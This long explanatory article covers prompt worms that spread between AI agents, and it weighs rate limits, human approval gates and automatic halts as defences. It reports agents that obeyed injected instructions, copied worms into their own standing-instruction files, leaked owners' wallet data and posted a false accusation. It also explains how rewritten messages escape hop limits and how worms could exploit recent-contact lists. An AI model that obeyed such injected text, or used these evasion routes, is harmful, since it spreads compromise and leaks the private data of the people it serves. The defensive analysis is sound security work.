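# Rate limits, human approval and automatic halts on AI agents' messages as defences against prompt worms

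## How a prompt worm spreads, and where message controls act

A prompt worm is text that causes an AI agent reading it to reproduce the text where other agents will read it. The name comes from the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. The best-known early computer worm, the Morris worm of 1988, reached roughly 10 percent of all connected computers within 24 hours, according to *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat*, a press article that uses the term "prompt worm" for the newer threat. The Morris worm exploited flaws in Unix software, whereas a prompt worm consists of instructions in ordinary language and spreads because language models tend to follow instructions in the text they receive.

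Researchers have built prompt worms in laboratories since 2024. Some proposed defences are designed to make the model ignore the worm's text. Three others restrict the messages that agents send. A rate limit caps how many messages an agent may send, or how many new recipients it may contact, in a given time. An approval gate holds an outgoing message until a person allows it. A circuit breaker stops an agent, a channel or a whole network from sending once traffic crosses a threshold. All three are meant to reduce how many other agents an infected agent reaches.

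### Agents and injected instructions

An LLM agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT. The model only produces text. The surrounding software treats some of that text as commands, such as to send an email, edit a file or post in a chat group. It carries out each command and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next one. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. It can use the computer's command line and a web browser, and it connects to more than 50 messaging platforms. It also keeps files of standing instructions, which it loads into the model's input at the start of every session. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, put the number of active OpenClaw instances above 40,000.

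The model works from a single body of text, the context window, which can hold the owner's request, the standing instructions and the contents of a stranger's email. Any of this text can influence what the model produces next, and prompt injection exploits this. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it as an attack in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model by placing malicious instructions in the conversation. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported OpenAI's view that the problem may never be fully solved.

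An injection becomes a worm when one of its instructions is to copy the whole text into the agent's output. OpenAI published a simple case in September 2026, which the Chinese news site IT之家 retells in *从沙箱逃逸到 AI“蠕虫”，OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件*. An agent was given an email to answer. The email contained hidden instructions for any automated agent reading it to reply in Spanish and paste the entire email into the reply. The agent did both, so its reply carried the hidden text to the next mailbox. If another agent handles that mailbox, the same thing can happen again. The instruction to reply in Spanish is a harmless stand-in for whatever an attacker might want done.

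### Morris II and Prompt Infection

Researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit made the prompt worm Morris II in 2024 and named it after the 1988 worm. They tried it on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the open-source LLaVA (Elgan, *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*). The abstract of their paper presents it as the first worm designed for connected generative-AI applications (reproduced in Schneier on Security, *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*).

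The tests used an email assistant that searches a database of past mail for useful material before drafting a reply. According to TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems*, the attacker sends an email containing the self-copying text, and the assistant's database stores it. When the user later answers a message, the assistant retrieves the stored email and copies the text into its draft. In the tests, the worm also stole credit card and social security numbers. Zhang and colleagues object that these were simplified assistants and that the spread stopped once the database search no longer returned the poisoned email.

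In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) moved the attack from separate users' assistants to groups of agents that work together. They simulated a chain in which one agent reads an outside document and passes its work to others that plan, summarise, edit and write, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They compared a self-copying prompt with one that only told the first agent to say something harmful to the second. When each agent saw only what its predecessors handed over, the non-copying prompt rarely got past two agents, while the self-copying prompt went further.

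They then simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The infection reached every agent by about turn 5 in the 10-agent town and about turn 11 in the 50-agent town. Infections grew almost exponentially at first and slowed as clean agents ran out, following the S-shaped (logistic) curve familiar from epidemics.

### AgentWorm

Both experiments used agents that the researchers had written for the purpose. Zhang and colleagues attacked unmodified OpenClaw, with its default settings, on an isolated private network. They count an agent as infected only when three things have happened.

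In the first stage, persistence, an agent reads a message from an infected peer and writes the worm into its own file of standing instructions. OpenClaw loads that file at every start, so the worm remains after the conversation that delivered it ends. In the second stage, execution, the agent restarts and carries out the attacker's task, such as collecting details about the host computer or fetching further commands from a web address. In the third, propagation, a second entry in the same file makes the agent attach the worm to its ordinary replies in shared channels. New agents read those replies, and the cycle repeats.

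The main experiment tested each combination of three delivery routes, three attacker's tasks and five language models 50 times, for 2,250 trials in all. The full cycle succeeded in 63% of them. Success rates by model ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. By route, they were 51% for a link to a web page, 55% for instructions sent directly in a message, and 82% for a recommendation to install an infected add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace.

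The 63% probably understates how readily the worm spreads, because a trial counts as a success only if the attacker's task also ran. Some models refused the task at restart but still attached the worm to their replies. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". If passing the worm on is enough to count as a success, the average across the five models is 73%. In other respects, the test may have made spreading easier than it would be on a real network. The researchers scripted the first infection, triggered the restarts themselves, ran all the agents on one physical machine, and checked for propagation by giving the infected agent a routine prompt in a fresh channel.

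A further experiment tracked chains of infection for up to five steps. Chains averaged 4.8 steps through add-ons, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Direct-message chains were the shortest because each model slightly reworded the instructions as it passed them on, making them vaguer with each copy.

### Have prompt worms appeared outside attack research?

Prompt worms have apparently not yet spread outside tests. The most relevant report is OpenAI's "Self-replicating prompt injections exist", published on 25 September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) gives the details. The finding dates from 27 June and came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. GPT-Red produced injections that made agents copy them into emails, files and code comments.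 Most cases involved research versions of the small model GPT-5.4-mini, but one in the workplace chat program Slack used GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls.

GPT-Red is an attack tool, so its output is not evidence that such prompts arise by accident or that criminals use them. IT之家 reports no known case in real use and quotes OpenAI as saying that it published because the type of attack was new, not because an incident had occurred. The type of attack was not entirely new, since Morris II and Prompt Infection are two years older, but it does seem new that an automated search arrived at self-copying text. As Cross points out, the published examples show only one agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents infecting one another.

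The same technique has also worked on a commercial product. Willison (2026) describes another research demonstration, in which Håkon Måløy targeted Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. Hidden instructions in a source document led Copilot to copy them into the new document it was drafting, and that document could then infect the next. Microsoft had 144 days' notice but had still not blocked the whole class of attack.

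### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists summarise the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of others that one case infects in a population where nobody else has the disease. For prompt worms it is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects in a clean population, and it is the product of three factors:

R = c × p × D

The contact rate, c, is the number of other agents that an infected agent exposes to the worm in a given time. The infection probability, p, is the chance that an exposed agent becomes infected and able to pass the worm on. The duration of infectiousness, D, is how long an infected agent goes on exposing others. If the product cpD is above one, each generation of infections is larger than the last, at least while clean agents remain plentiful. If it is below one, the outbreak dies out.

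Suppose an infected agent exposes four clean agents a day, each has a one-in-four chance of infection, and the infected agent stays infectious for three days. Then R = 4 × 0.25 × 3 = 3. One infected agent infects three more, those three infect nine, and those nine infect 27. To end the outbreak, defenders have to cut R by more than two thirds, and it makes no difference to R which factor they cut.

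| Control | Factor it changes | What brings R below one in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Contact rate | Fewer than 1.33 newly exposed agents a day, down from four |
| Approval gate | Contact rate | Reviewers stop more than two thirds of the infected messages |
| Circuit breaker | Duration of infectiousness | The halt comes within the first day and lasts until someone cleans the agent |

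Because the factors multiply, measures that are too weak to stop a worm on their own can stop it in combination. A rate limit of two new agents a day leaves R at 1.5, and so does a reviewer who catches half of the infected messages. Together they reduce R to 0.75, though one infected agent would still lead to an outbreak of four agents on average, including itself, before the worm died out.

The circuit breaker's entry in the table is conditional, because a halt stops the agent from sending but leaves the worm in its files. Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials and found the worm still in place every time. If an operator lifts the halt without cleaning the agent, the infectious period resumes. Cleanup ends it for good. The cleanup rate, which is the share of infected agents restored to a clean state in each round of interaction, determines how long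 an infection lasts on average. If operators clean a third of infected agents each day, for example, the average is three days.

In Lee and Tiwari's simulated town, the worm's spread depended on how long its text stayed among the memories that agents retrieved. Each agent kept a memory of past conversations, and before each new one the software retrieved the three memories that scored highest on importance, relevance and recency. In the runs that infected the whole town, the worm included wording meant to make the model rate it as important. Without that wording, the agents met just as often, but the worm's text soon dropped out of the retrieved memories and the number of infected agents quickly fell to zero.

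Message controls mostly don't change the infection probability, which may already be much lower for some agents than the AgentWorm figures suggest. Willison recounts a public challenge in which about 2,000 people tried 6,000 times to extract a secret by email from an OpenClaw agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and all of the attempts failed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newer models in Claude Code, its coding agent. Neither test involved self-copying text, and Willison wants more independent confirmation of the second. If such resistance carried over to worms, message controls would be less necessary. With an infection probability of 1%, R in the example would be 0.12 without any controls. The three controls are mainly useful for models as compliant as most of those in the AgentWorm trial.

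Zhang and colleagues define R₀ as contacts per cycle times success rate, which, unlike the usual definition, leaves out how long an agent stays infectious. Their figure of 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 is therefore the number of new infections per infected agent in each cycle, and it assumes five contacts per cycle. This figure is the starting point for a projection of spread among 40,000 agents.

The other caution is that a limit that looks sufficient within one team's agents may fail once those agents can write to another team's. Suppose a company has email agents and coding agents, and each infected agent infects on average 0.6 agents of its own kind and 0.5 of the other. The worm would die out within either group alone, but across the company each infection causes 1.1 more, so the outbreak grows. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, works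 through a similar case with invented numbers and gets a combined value of 1.092 from two groups that are each below one.

### Messages, recipients and contacts

The contact rate counts agents exposed to the worm, but the software that enforces a limit usually counts something easier to observe, such as messages or recipients. A message is one act of sending, its recipients are the accounts it reaches, and its fan-out is the number of recipients. A contact occurs only when an agent reads the worm.

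An infected agent in a chat group might post once to 40 other members, of whom 30 are agents that read every post and ten are people. That post counts as one message, 40 recipients and 30 contacts. If each contact has a one in four chance of infection, the post would infect seven or eight agents on average. A cap of one message an hour would not prevent any of these infections, but a cap on new recipients might if the system counts the group as 40 recipients rather than one.

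Lee and Tiwari compared trials in which every agent in the chain saw the complete message history with trials in which each saw only part of it. The self-copying prompt's success rate was about 20% lower with partial history, where a single agent that failed to pass the prompt on broke the chain. On GPT-4o, self-copying gave the attacker far less of an advantage when the full history was visible, about 14% in most types of attack, presumably because the shared history carried the text to every agent anyway.

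An infected agent can also send many messages to a single contact. In the AgentWorm trials, it could make up to three attempts on a target, each lasting up to eight conversational turns, so one infection might take 24 turns. The average success rate across the five models was 46% on the first attempt and 63% after all three. A cap on repeated messages to the same agent would thus lower the infection probability without changing the contact rate. An approval gate would also lower the infection probability, since a reviewer who sees a long exchange has several chances to stop it.

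An agent can be exposed to a prompt worm without receiving a message. With Måløy's Word documents and the files in OpenAI's experiments, an agent saved the text, and whichever agent opened the file next was exposed. Controls that monitor only outgoing messages do not cover this route unless they count writing to a shared file as sending a message.

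## The case for limiting how fast agents can forward

Computer worms of the early 2000s found new victims by trying one network address after another, and the fastest tried hundreds a second. Uninfected machines connect less often and mostly return to machines they used recently. Matthew Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) therefore proposed limiting connections to new machines, which should take away most of a worm's speed and barely affect a normal user.

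Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (2004), estimated how much a rate limit would slow a worm. The worm Nimda tried to infect about 400 new web servers a second, whereas normal machines contact at most about one. A limit of one a second would slow Nimda by a factor of 400, so a spread that took a day would take more than a year. Defenders could use that time to write software patches and update antivirus programs. According to Balthrop and colleagues, throttling slows an epidemic without ending it, and it works only where the worm's traffic differs clearly from normal traffic.

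A rate limit also works against worms that no one has seen before. Antivirus programs of the time looked for fragments of known malicious code, so someone had to capture and analyse each new worm before the programs could detect it. Rate limits should have the same advantage against prompt worms, whose wording can change with every copy.

A rate limit also does not depend on the shape of the network, unlike protecting the best-connected machines. In the networks that Balthrop and colleagues measured, preventing an epidemic would have required protecting the best-connected 10% of users if the worm spread through address books, but 87% if it spread between people who had recently exchanged email.

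### How the virus throttle works

Williamson called his defence a virus throttle. It runs on the user's own machine and does nothing to keep a worm out. It only makes it harder for the worm to leave, so most of the benefit goes to other people's machines. Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a version that follows these rules:

1. The program keeps a list of up to five addresses that the machine has contacted recently. A connection to any address on the list goes through at once.
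2. If the address is new and the list has a free place, the program adds the address and lets the connection through.
3. If the address is new and the list is full, the program puts the request in a delay queue.
4. Once a second, the program releases the request at the head of the queue, along with any others to the same address. That address joins the list and the oldest one drops off. If nothing is waiting and the list is full, the oldest address drops off anyway, which makes room for one new contact.
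5. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the program blocks all further connections from the machine.

The user can connect to five recent machines as often as they like, and to about one new machine a second. In an interview with Conrath for *Time to ‘throttle’ computer viruses*, Williamson compared the queue to a bucket with a hole that lets out one drop a second. The bucket stays empty if one drop a second goes in, but if 400 a second go in, it fills up while still letting out only one.

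The last rule, added in 2003, makes the throttle a simple circuit breaker as well as a rate limit. Until the queue is full, a mistake only briefly delays a legitimate user, because the program holds connections instead of discarding them.

### Tests on real worms

Twycross and Williamson infected a Windows machine on an isolated network with Nimda, and then with a harmless test worm whose speed they could set. They also tried a variant of the throttle on Slammer, a worm that used a different network protocol. The table gives some of their results.

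| Worm | Connection attempts per second | Time until the throttle blocked the machine | Connections let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 seconds | 2 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 seconds | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

The results for the slower worms can be calculated from the throttle's rules. If a worm tries r new addresses a second and the throttle releases one, the queue grows by r − 1 a second and reaches 100 after 100 / (r − 1) seconds. For 20 attempts a second, that gives 5.3 seconds, close to the measured 5.44. The times for Nimda and Slammer are too short for a queue of 100 to fill at a steady rate, so those worms presumably sent their attempts in bursts. By the same formula, a worm that tries two new addresses a second runs for 100 seconds and makes about 100 connections before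 the throttle blocks it, while a worm that tries only one a second never triggers the block.

The throttle has to be widespread to protect a network. On a test network of 16 machines, Nimda could not spread at all when every machine had the throttle, but with a quarter of them unprotected it still reached about half the network in 20 minutes.

The throttle barely affected normal traffic. Researchers who ran it on their own machines reported no loss of performance. Twycross and Williamson also recorded traffic on Hewlett-Packard's internal network and replayed it through a simulation of the throttle. Most connections passed without delay, and no legitimate traffic resembled a worm's. However, these results were preliminary and came from one company's staff, and human web browsing in 2003 is a poor guide to an AI agent's normal traffic.

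### Email and instant messaging

Messages between agents are more like email and chat than raw network connections. Williamson built an email throttle in 2003 on the same reasoning, that a virus sends far more messages than a person does, and to different addresses. When he tested it with real viruses, it quickly slowed and stopped them.

One email can have many recipients, so the throttle that Williamson, Griffin and Norman (2008) patented in *Propagation of viruses through an information technology network* counts recipients. Each sender has an allowance that grows by one for every interval in which they send nothing, up to a maximum, and falls by one for each recipient of a message. If the allowance grows by one a minute and can't exceed ten, then after a quiet spell a message to four people goes out at once, but a message to 40 goes to the first ten and reaches the other 30 only as the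 allowance recovers. In another version, the program holds the whole message until the allowance covers every recipient.

The limit could be much tighter for instant messaging, because people chat regularly with only a few of their contacts, even if their contact list is long. Williamson's SC Media article *IM security* suggests a list of five recent contacts and a limit of about two new contacts a day. That is about 43,000 times stricter than one a second, yet Williamson expected few users to notice, and operators could raise the limit for those who did.

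At a 2003 conference, Neal Hindocha and Eric Chien argued that throttling was unlikely to succeed against instant messaging worms because the worms could spread so quickly. Williamson and Parry replied with an analysis of 710 users of a messaging server. They concluded from the users' contact lists that a worm would spread more slowly and to fewer users than Hindocha and Chien predicted. They also concluded, based on the users' normal behaviour, that a throttle could slow and stop it.

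### A throttle for an agent's messages

The same rules work for an agent if recipients replace network addresses. In the following example, with invented settings, the throttle keeps a list of five recent contacts, releases one held message an hour and blocks the agent when ten messages are waiting. The list starts as A, B, C, D and E, with A the oldest.

| Time | Event | What the throttle does | Recent contacts afterwards | Messages waiting |
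|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Hourly release, with nothing waiting | Drops A from the list | B, C, D, E | 0 |
| 9:10 | The agent writes to F, a new contact | Sends the message and adds F | B, C, D, E, F | 0 |
| 9:20 | The agent writes to G, another new contact | Holds the message | B, C, D, E, F | 1 |
| 10:00 | Hourly release | Sends the message to G, who replaces B | C, D, E, F, G | 0 |
| 10:05 | The agent reads a worm and forwards it to C | Sends the message | C, D, E, F, G | 0 |
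| 10:06 to 10:15 | The agent forwards the worm to ten strangers, one a minute | Holds all ten, then blocks the agent | C, D, E, F, G | 10 |

The throttle delays one legitimate message by 40 minutes and limits the worm to one other agent. Without it, the worm would have reached 11 agents in 11 minutes and kept spreading.

The example also has two weak points, one of which is the release rate. A worm that wrote to one stranger an hour would never fill the queue and could reach 24 new agents a day. In the earlier example with a reproduction number of 3, reaching more than 1.33 a day was enough for the outbreak to grow. An hourly release would therefore be far too fast to contain a worm, even though it seems cautious for email.

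The other weak point is the list of recent contacts. In arguing for the instant-messaging throttle, Williamson assumed that a worm would not know whom the user had been talking to, and so would mostly pick people who were not on the list. A prompt worm runs inside an agent that can usually read its own past messages. If the worm forwards itself to all five recent contacts and each has a one-in-four chance of infection, it infects 1.25 agents on average without any delay. An operator could close this gap by counting every forward towards the allowance, whether or not the recipient is new, but this would also slow down ordinary conversations. Whether any limit based on normal traffic can work depends on how well a worm can spread through those conversations.

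### Different kinds of limit

Platforms can limit how quickly an agent contacts new recipients, but they more often cap the number of messages, because messages are easy to count. They could also cap how many recipients each message has, or how many times agents may pass it on. A worm could get around each of these limits in a different way.

| Limit | What the software counts | What can still get through |
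|---|---|---|
| Message cap | Messages that an agent sends in a given time | One post in a channel with many readers |
| New-recipient cap | Recipients that the agent has not contacted recently | Forwards to recent contacts, and posts in a channel if the channel counts as one recipient |
| Fan-out cap | Recipients of a single message | A series of messages to a few recipients each |
| Hop limit | Times that agents have forwarded a message | A newly written message with the same instructions |
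| Action limit | An agent's model calls or uses of its tools | A forward that takes only a few actions |

A fan-out cap can contain a worm only if it counts readers. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, a study of AI agents that trade on financial markets, Wang and Saxena (2026) used published success rates for prompt injection to estimate how worms spread among agents. They calculated that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel read by ten agents, even if those agents used the frontier model that best resisted hidden instructions in a recent test. By a simple estimate, ten readers are enough if an infected post takes over more than one in ten of them.

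With a hop limit, the software attaches a counter to each message, raises it by one at every forward and refuses to forward the message again once the counter reaches the limit. This caps the number of generations in an outbreak, but each infected agent can still infect as many others as before. With a reproduction number of 3 and a limit of three hops, an outbreak that starts with one agent ends at 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 infected agents.

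A hop limit works only if the count follows the worm from message to message. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) recommends hop limits but also describes an attack that would probably defeat a simple one. A researcher posing as an attacker asked one agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" to a second agent and report back what it learned. The first agent wrote a new, friendlier request instead of forwarding the original, and nothing in it pointed to the attacker. The messaging software would presumably treat such a message as an original and start counting from zero. The worm in the AgentWorm study might escape a hop limit for the same reason, since it travels in newly written replies. To keep count, the software would have to record which incoming messages influenced each outgoing one, and that is difficult when an agent's context window and memory hold text from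 many senders.

### Microsoft's relay message

The same Microsoft study, published in April 2026, tested a self-forwarding message on an internal platform that already had limits. The platform had more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. They ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class models, and a timer woke each of them every few minutes. They could post in a public forum, send direct messages, schedule meetings, transfer currency and trade goods. Agents had to wait 30 minutes between posts, and the platform limited their use of tools. They lost access to some tools if other agents rated their posts poorly. The agents had already been talking to each other for several weeks when the test took place.

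The researchers sent one message to one agent and presented it as a relay game. The message told the agent to retrieve its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, choose another agent from the directory and forward the same instructions. Without further action by the researchers, all six agents in the test group disclosed the data and passed the instructions on. After six hops the message returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes. It used over 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for, and stopped only when the agents reached the limits on how many actions they could take.

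The action limits worked without anyone having to recognise the attack. Nothing else stopped the message, which might otherwise have kept circulating and running up costs for much longer. This supports setting a fixed limit that no agent can get around by persuasion. But the limits took effect only after all six agents had disclosed the data. They also gave the worm a way to disable agents, since those that had used up their allowance relaying the message might have had none left for their owners' work.

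The 30-minute delay between an agent's posts evidently did not stop the message, which passed through six agents and kept circulating in less time than that. The delay applied to posts, and the relay probably travelled by direct message. But even a delay on direct messages or a cap of one new recipient a day would not have prevented the first round, because each of the six agents had to forward the message only once and neither limit blocks a first forward. A limit of three hops, however, would have cut the chain halfway if the software had counted the forwards correctly.

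Another Microsoft experiment, which did not involve a worm, shows how activity can shift to actions that a limit does not cover. The researchers got an agent to post a false accusation against another agent. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. With a 30-minute wait between comments, those 108 would have taken more than two days, so the delay probably did not apply to comments.

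The relay test was small, and Microsoft Research reports no comparison with tighter or looser limits. The test message also passed from each agent to only one other, so it did not multiply. A worm that told each agent to write to three others could have reached more agents within the same number of actions, if forwarding took few of them.

### Limits on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, publishes its limits in an instruction file for agents. One version of the file allows each agent ten posts and 50 comments an hour, and 100 requests a minute to Moltbook's servers. Each agent also needs a human owner with an X account, and each account may have only one agent. Without that last rule, an attacker could multiply any per-agent limit by running many agents. Other published versions are stricter. Smithery's version, *Moltbook*, allows one post every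 30 minutes, and a copy from Implexa allows one comment every 20 seconds and at most 50 a day.

Even the stricter limits are loose compared with the virus throttle, which is set just above normal use. A limit of one post every 30 minutes allows 48 a day. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) identified about 175,000 agents on Moltbook, which reported 2.36 million posts in its first two months, or roughly one post per agent every four or five days. Most agents could post 200 times as often as they do without reaching the limit. Such a limit would hardly slow a worm, though it may protect the servers and discourage spam.

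From 8 February 2026, Moltbook set tighter limits for new agents, allowing them three posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. *Form Without Function* (2026) compared newcomers before and after the change and found that their average number of first-day actions fell by 88%, from 33 to 4. The limit probably explains only part of this fall, as four actions is far below what it allows. Nearly three times as many agents joined in the period after the change, and many of them may have been inactive. The rule would slow an attacker who registers new accounts, but a worm can spread through agents that joined long ago.

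*Form Without Function* also covers changes to Moltbook's instructions to agents, which the platform did not enforce. On 5 February it told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. Such a change could raise a worm's contact rate even if nobody posted more, because agents that check in more often are more likely to read an infected post. On 1 March the platform told agents not to post just because time had passed, and the number of posts per day fell by 48%. That is a large effect, but it depends on agents following the platform's instructions, and an infected agent also has the worm's instructions to follow. A limit meant to contain a worm has to be part of the software that delivers the messages, where the model cannot override it.

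### How low would a limit have to be?

Microsoft Research calls for hop limits, rate limits and added friction against viral spread, but does not propose numbers. As a rough guide, the reproduction number must stay below one for an outbreak to die out. This means that an infected agent must expose fewer than 1/p others before someone cleans it, where p is the infection probability. The maximum is 99 agents if p is 1%, nine if it is 10%, and one at the AgentWorm average of 73%.

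A team of agents with fixed tasks might manage with a limit of nine, especially if each agent writes to only a few others, but no agent whose job involves writing to several others could work with a limit of one. On an open network such as Moltbook, one post can reach more than nine agents, so a cap on posts cannot be set low enough unless the platform also restricts how many agents see each post. A rate limit can therefore slow a worm as infectious as the one in the AgentWorm trials, but other controls are also needed to stop it.

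## The case for human approval before an agent sends, and whether people catch bad messages

A prompt worm needs each infected agent to send its text onward without anyone stepping in. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenClaw by default carries out whatever action the model chooses without separate authorisation, and many owners add standing instructions such as "default to action, not permission". An approval gate puts a person between an infected agent and the next one. If that person refuses the message, it isn't sent, however well the worm works on language models.

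Requiring approval can help even if the reviewer approves a bad message, because the message waits at each hop until the reviewer answers. Microsoft's relay message passed through six agents in under half an hour. If a reviewer at each hop had taken four hours to answer, the six hops would have taken a day, and operators would have had that day to find the first infected agent. Reviewers who approve within seconds add almost no delay.

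Reviewers can also report an infected agent, which a rate limit can't do. In the earlier example with a reproduction number of 3, an infected agent stayed infectious for three days. If a reviewer's report led operators to clean the agent after one day, the reproduction number would fall to 1, even if every message before the report had been sent.

A user can refuse a message without reporting the agent, though. According to Microsoft, the "Cancel" button in an approval request from Copilot Cowork, its agent for office work, stops one action, and the agent continues with the rest of the task. A user who mistakes a strange paragraph for an ordinary model error might cancel the message and carry on, leaving the worm in the agent's files.

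### Which messages to hold, and for how long

The strictest approval rule holds every message until a person approves it. Agents that write to each other all day would produce a great many approval requests, so an operator might hold only messages that leave the organisation, or only the first message to a new recipient.

Holding only external messages for approval keeps a worm from moving between companies but lets it spread freely inside one. Some products already let agents message each other internally. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sessions can look up other agents and send them text directly. If each infected agent inside the company infects more than one other on average, the reviewers of external messages would eventually face requests from many infected agents at once.

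A first-contact gate works like Williamson's list of recent contacts, except that a person decides whether to allow a new contact instead of the system delaying it. OpenAI uses such a gate for its coding agent, Codex. *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. A first-contact gate on messages would share the throttle's weakness, because a worm could forward itself to everyone the agent already writes to.

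The agent can either stop until the person answers or leave the message in a queue and go on with other work. OpenClaw uses a queue for shell command approvals. It says the software immediately gives the agent a reference number and treats the request as denied if nobody answers in time. Unanswered messages should be denied too, because sending them after a timeout would only delay a worm. But queues encourage people to approve requests in batches. When several requests are waiting in Copilot Cowork, the user can click "Approve All", which could release a worm along with legitimate messages.

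The reviewer is usually the person the agent works for. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, has a feature called human supervision that lets the builder of an agent that operates a computer name someone else to receive its requests. A person who reviewed messages from many agents might notice the same odd paragraph in several of them, which no single user could, but would know less about what each agent was supposed to be doing.

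### What one approval covers, and what the reviewer sees

A person can approve a single message, all messages to one recipient, or a whole type of action. ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages offers the first two, as "Allow once" and "Always allow sending to this chat", and OpenAI warns that always allowing a chat removes the final review (iClarified, 2026). If a user chose that option last month to arrange lunch, a worm can use the same permission today. In a group chat, the permission presumably covers everyone in it.

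Microsoft says that for one kind of Copilot plugin, Copilot normally offers "Always allow" for operations that only fetch data, but not for those that create, change or delete something. Sending a message would normally belong to the second group, so each message would need its own approval.

Products also differ in what they show the reviewer. Copilot Cowork previews some actions, such as a draft email or Teams message, and labels those that are medium-risk or high-risk. It keeps the technical details behind a "Show parameters" button. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the tester clicked "Details" to read the exact email before clicking "Allow". A user in a hurry could presumably approve the email without reading it.

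The software must then send exactly what the person approved. According to OpenClaw, its software freezes the details of an action when a plugin asks for approval. Other plugins can block the action but can't change it. Attackers may also try to make the approval request misleading.

### How current products handle sending

Most large products require the user's approval before sending a message unless the user has chosen otherwise, but the exceptions are broad. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* with those described above for Apple Messages, Copilot Cowork and OpenClaw.

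| Product | What happens when the agent tries to send | How the user can avoid later requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with Apple Messages | The user approves the message and its recipients | Always allow sending to that chat |
| ChatGPT with other connected apps | Depends on the permission level, and sending may need review | Choose a broader permission level, where available |
| Claude with Gmail, outside auto mode | The user approves each send, reply or forward | Switch to auto mode, or allow the action permanently if the organisation permits it |
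| Claude with Gmail, in auto mode | The message goes out unless an automated check flags it or the organisation requires approval | No request by default |
| Copilot Cowork | The user approves each email or Teams post | "Don't ask again" for similar actions in the same conversation |
| OpenClaw, default settings | The message goes out | No request by default |

ChatGPT's permission levels for connected apps range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". In approval requests, OpenAI does not offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces, such as a company's, or to anyone for actions that need additional safety review.

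Anthropic has moved furthest from human approval. In auto mode, a second model reviews Claude's actions in the user's place. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several paid plans would use this mode by default from 14 August, and an October update extended the change to most Claude apps. Anthropic warns Gmail users that the automated check can miss risky actions. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises users to watch closely or consider going back to manual approval for work with real consequences, including "messages sent as you".

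OpenClaw leaves approval to its operators. They can install plugins that inspect or change an agent's messages, or that require approval before the agent uses a tool, according to OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks*. They can also block sending on particular channels, such as Discord groups, though OpenClaw's example allows everything else. These protections work only if operators enable them, and when Zhang and colleagues examined public OpenClaw configurations, none had enabled the critical controls that could break the worm's cycle.

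An approval gate also has to work whatever the model has read, or a worm could tell the agent not to ask for approval. Copilot Studio is due to get a setting that holds every use of a chosen tool, such as one that sends email, for approval regardless of the agent's instructions. Microsoft (2026) listed it as in development in September. Standards for connecting agents to tools cannot guarantee such a gate. Ou points out in a blog post that the widely used Model Context Protocol requires the user's consent before an agent uses any tool but cannot enforce this.

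### How often people approve, and what they miss

People approve almost everything that coding agents ask to do. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 figures. These requests were for actions such as running commands and editing files, and no comparable figures seem to exist for requests to send messages.

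A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If 97% of the requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits before starting a task, so they are evidently willing to refuse. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and judging that is easier than spotting a danger.

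To find out what reviewers miss, Anthropic had a research vendor test 1,053 paid participants. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the participant approved it.

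Only 143 of the 1,053 participants, or 13.6%, refused. The auto mode classifier, the model that reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Participants caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so adding their review as a second check would have raised the combined catch rate to just 89.6%.

The catch rate also fell as reviewers handled more requests, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more. This fits habituation, the tendency to respond less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. However, different people saw the dangerous command at different points, and those who got through 50 or more requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Even at the early rate, reviewers would miss about five out of six dangerous commands.

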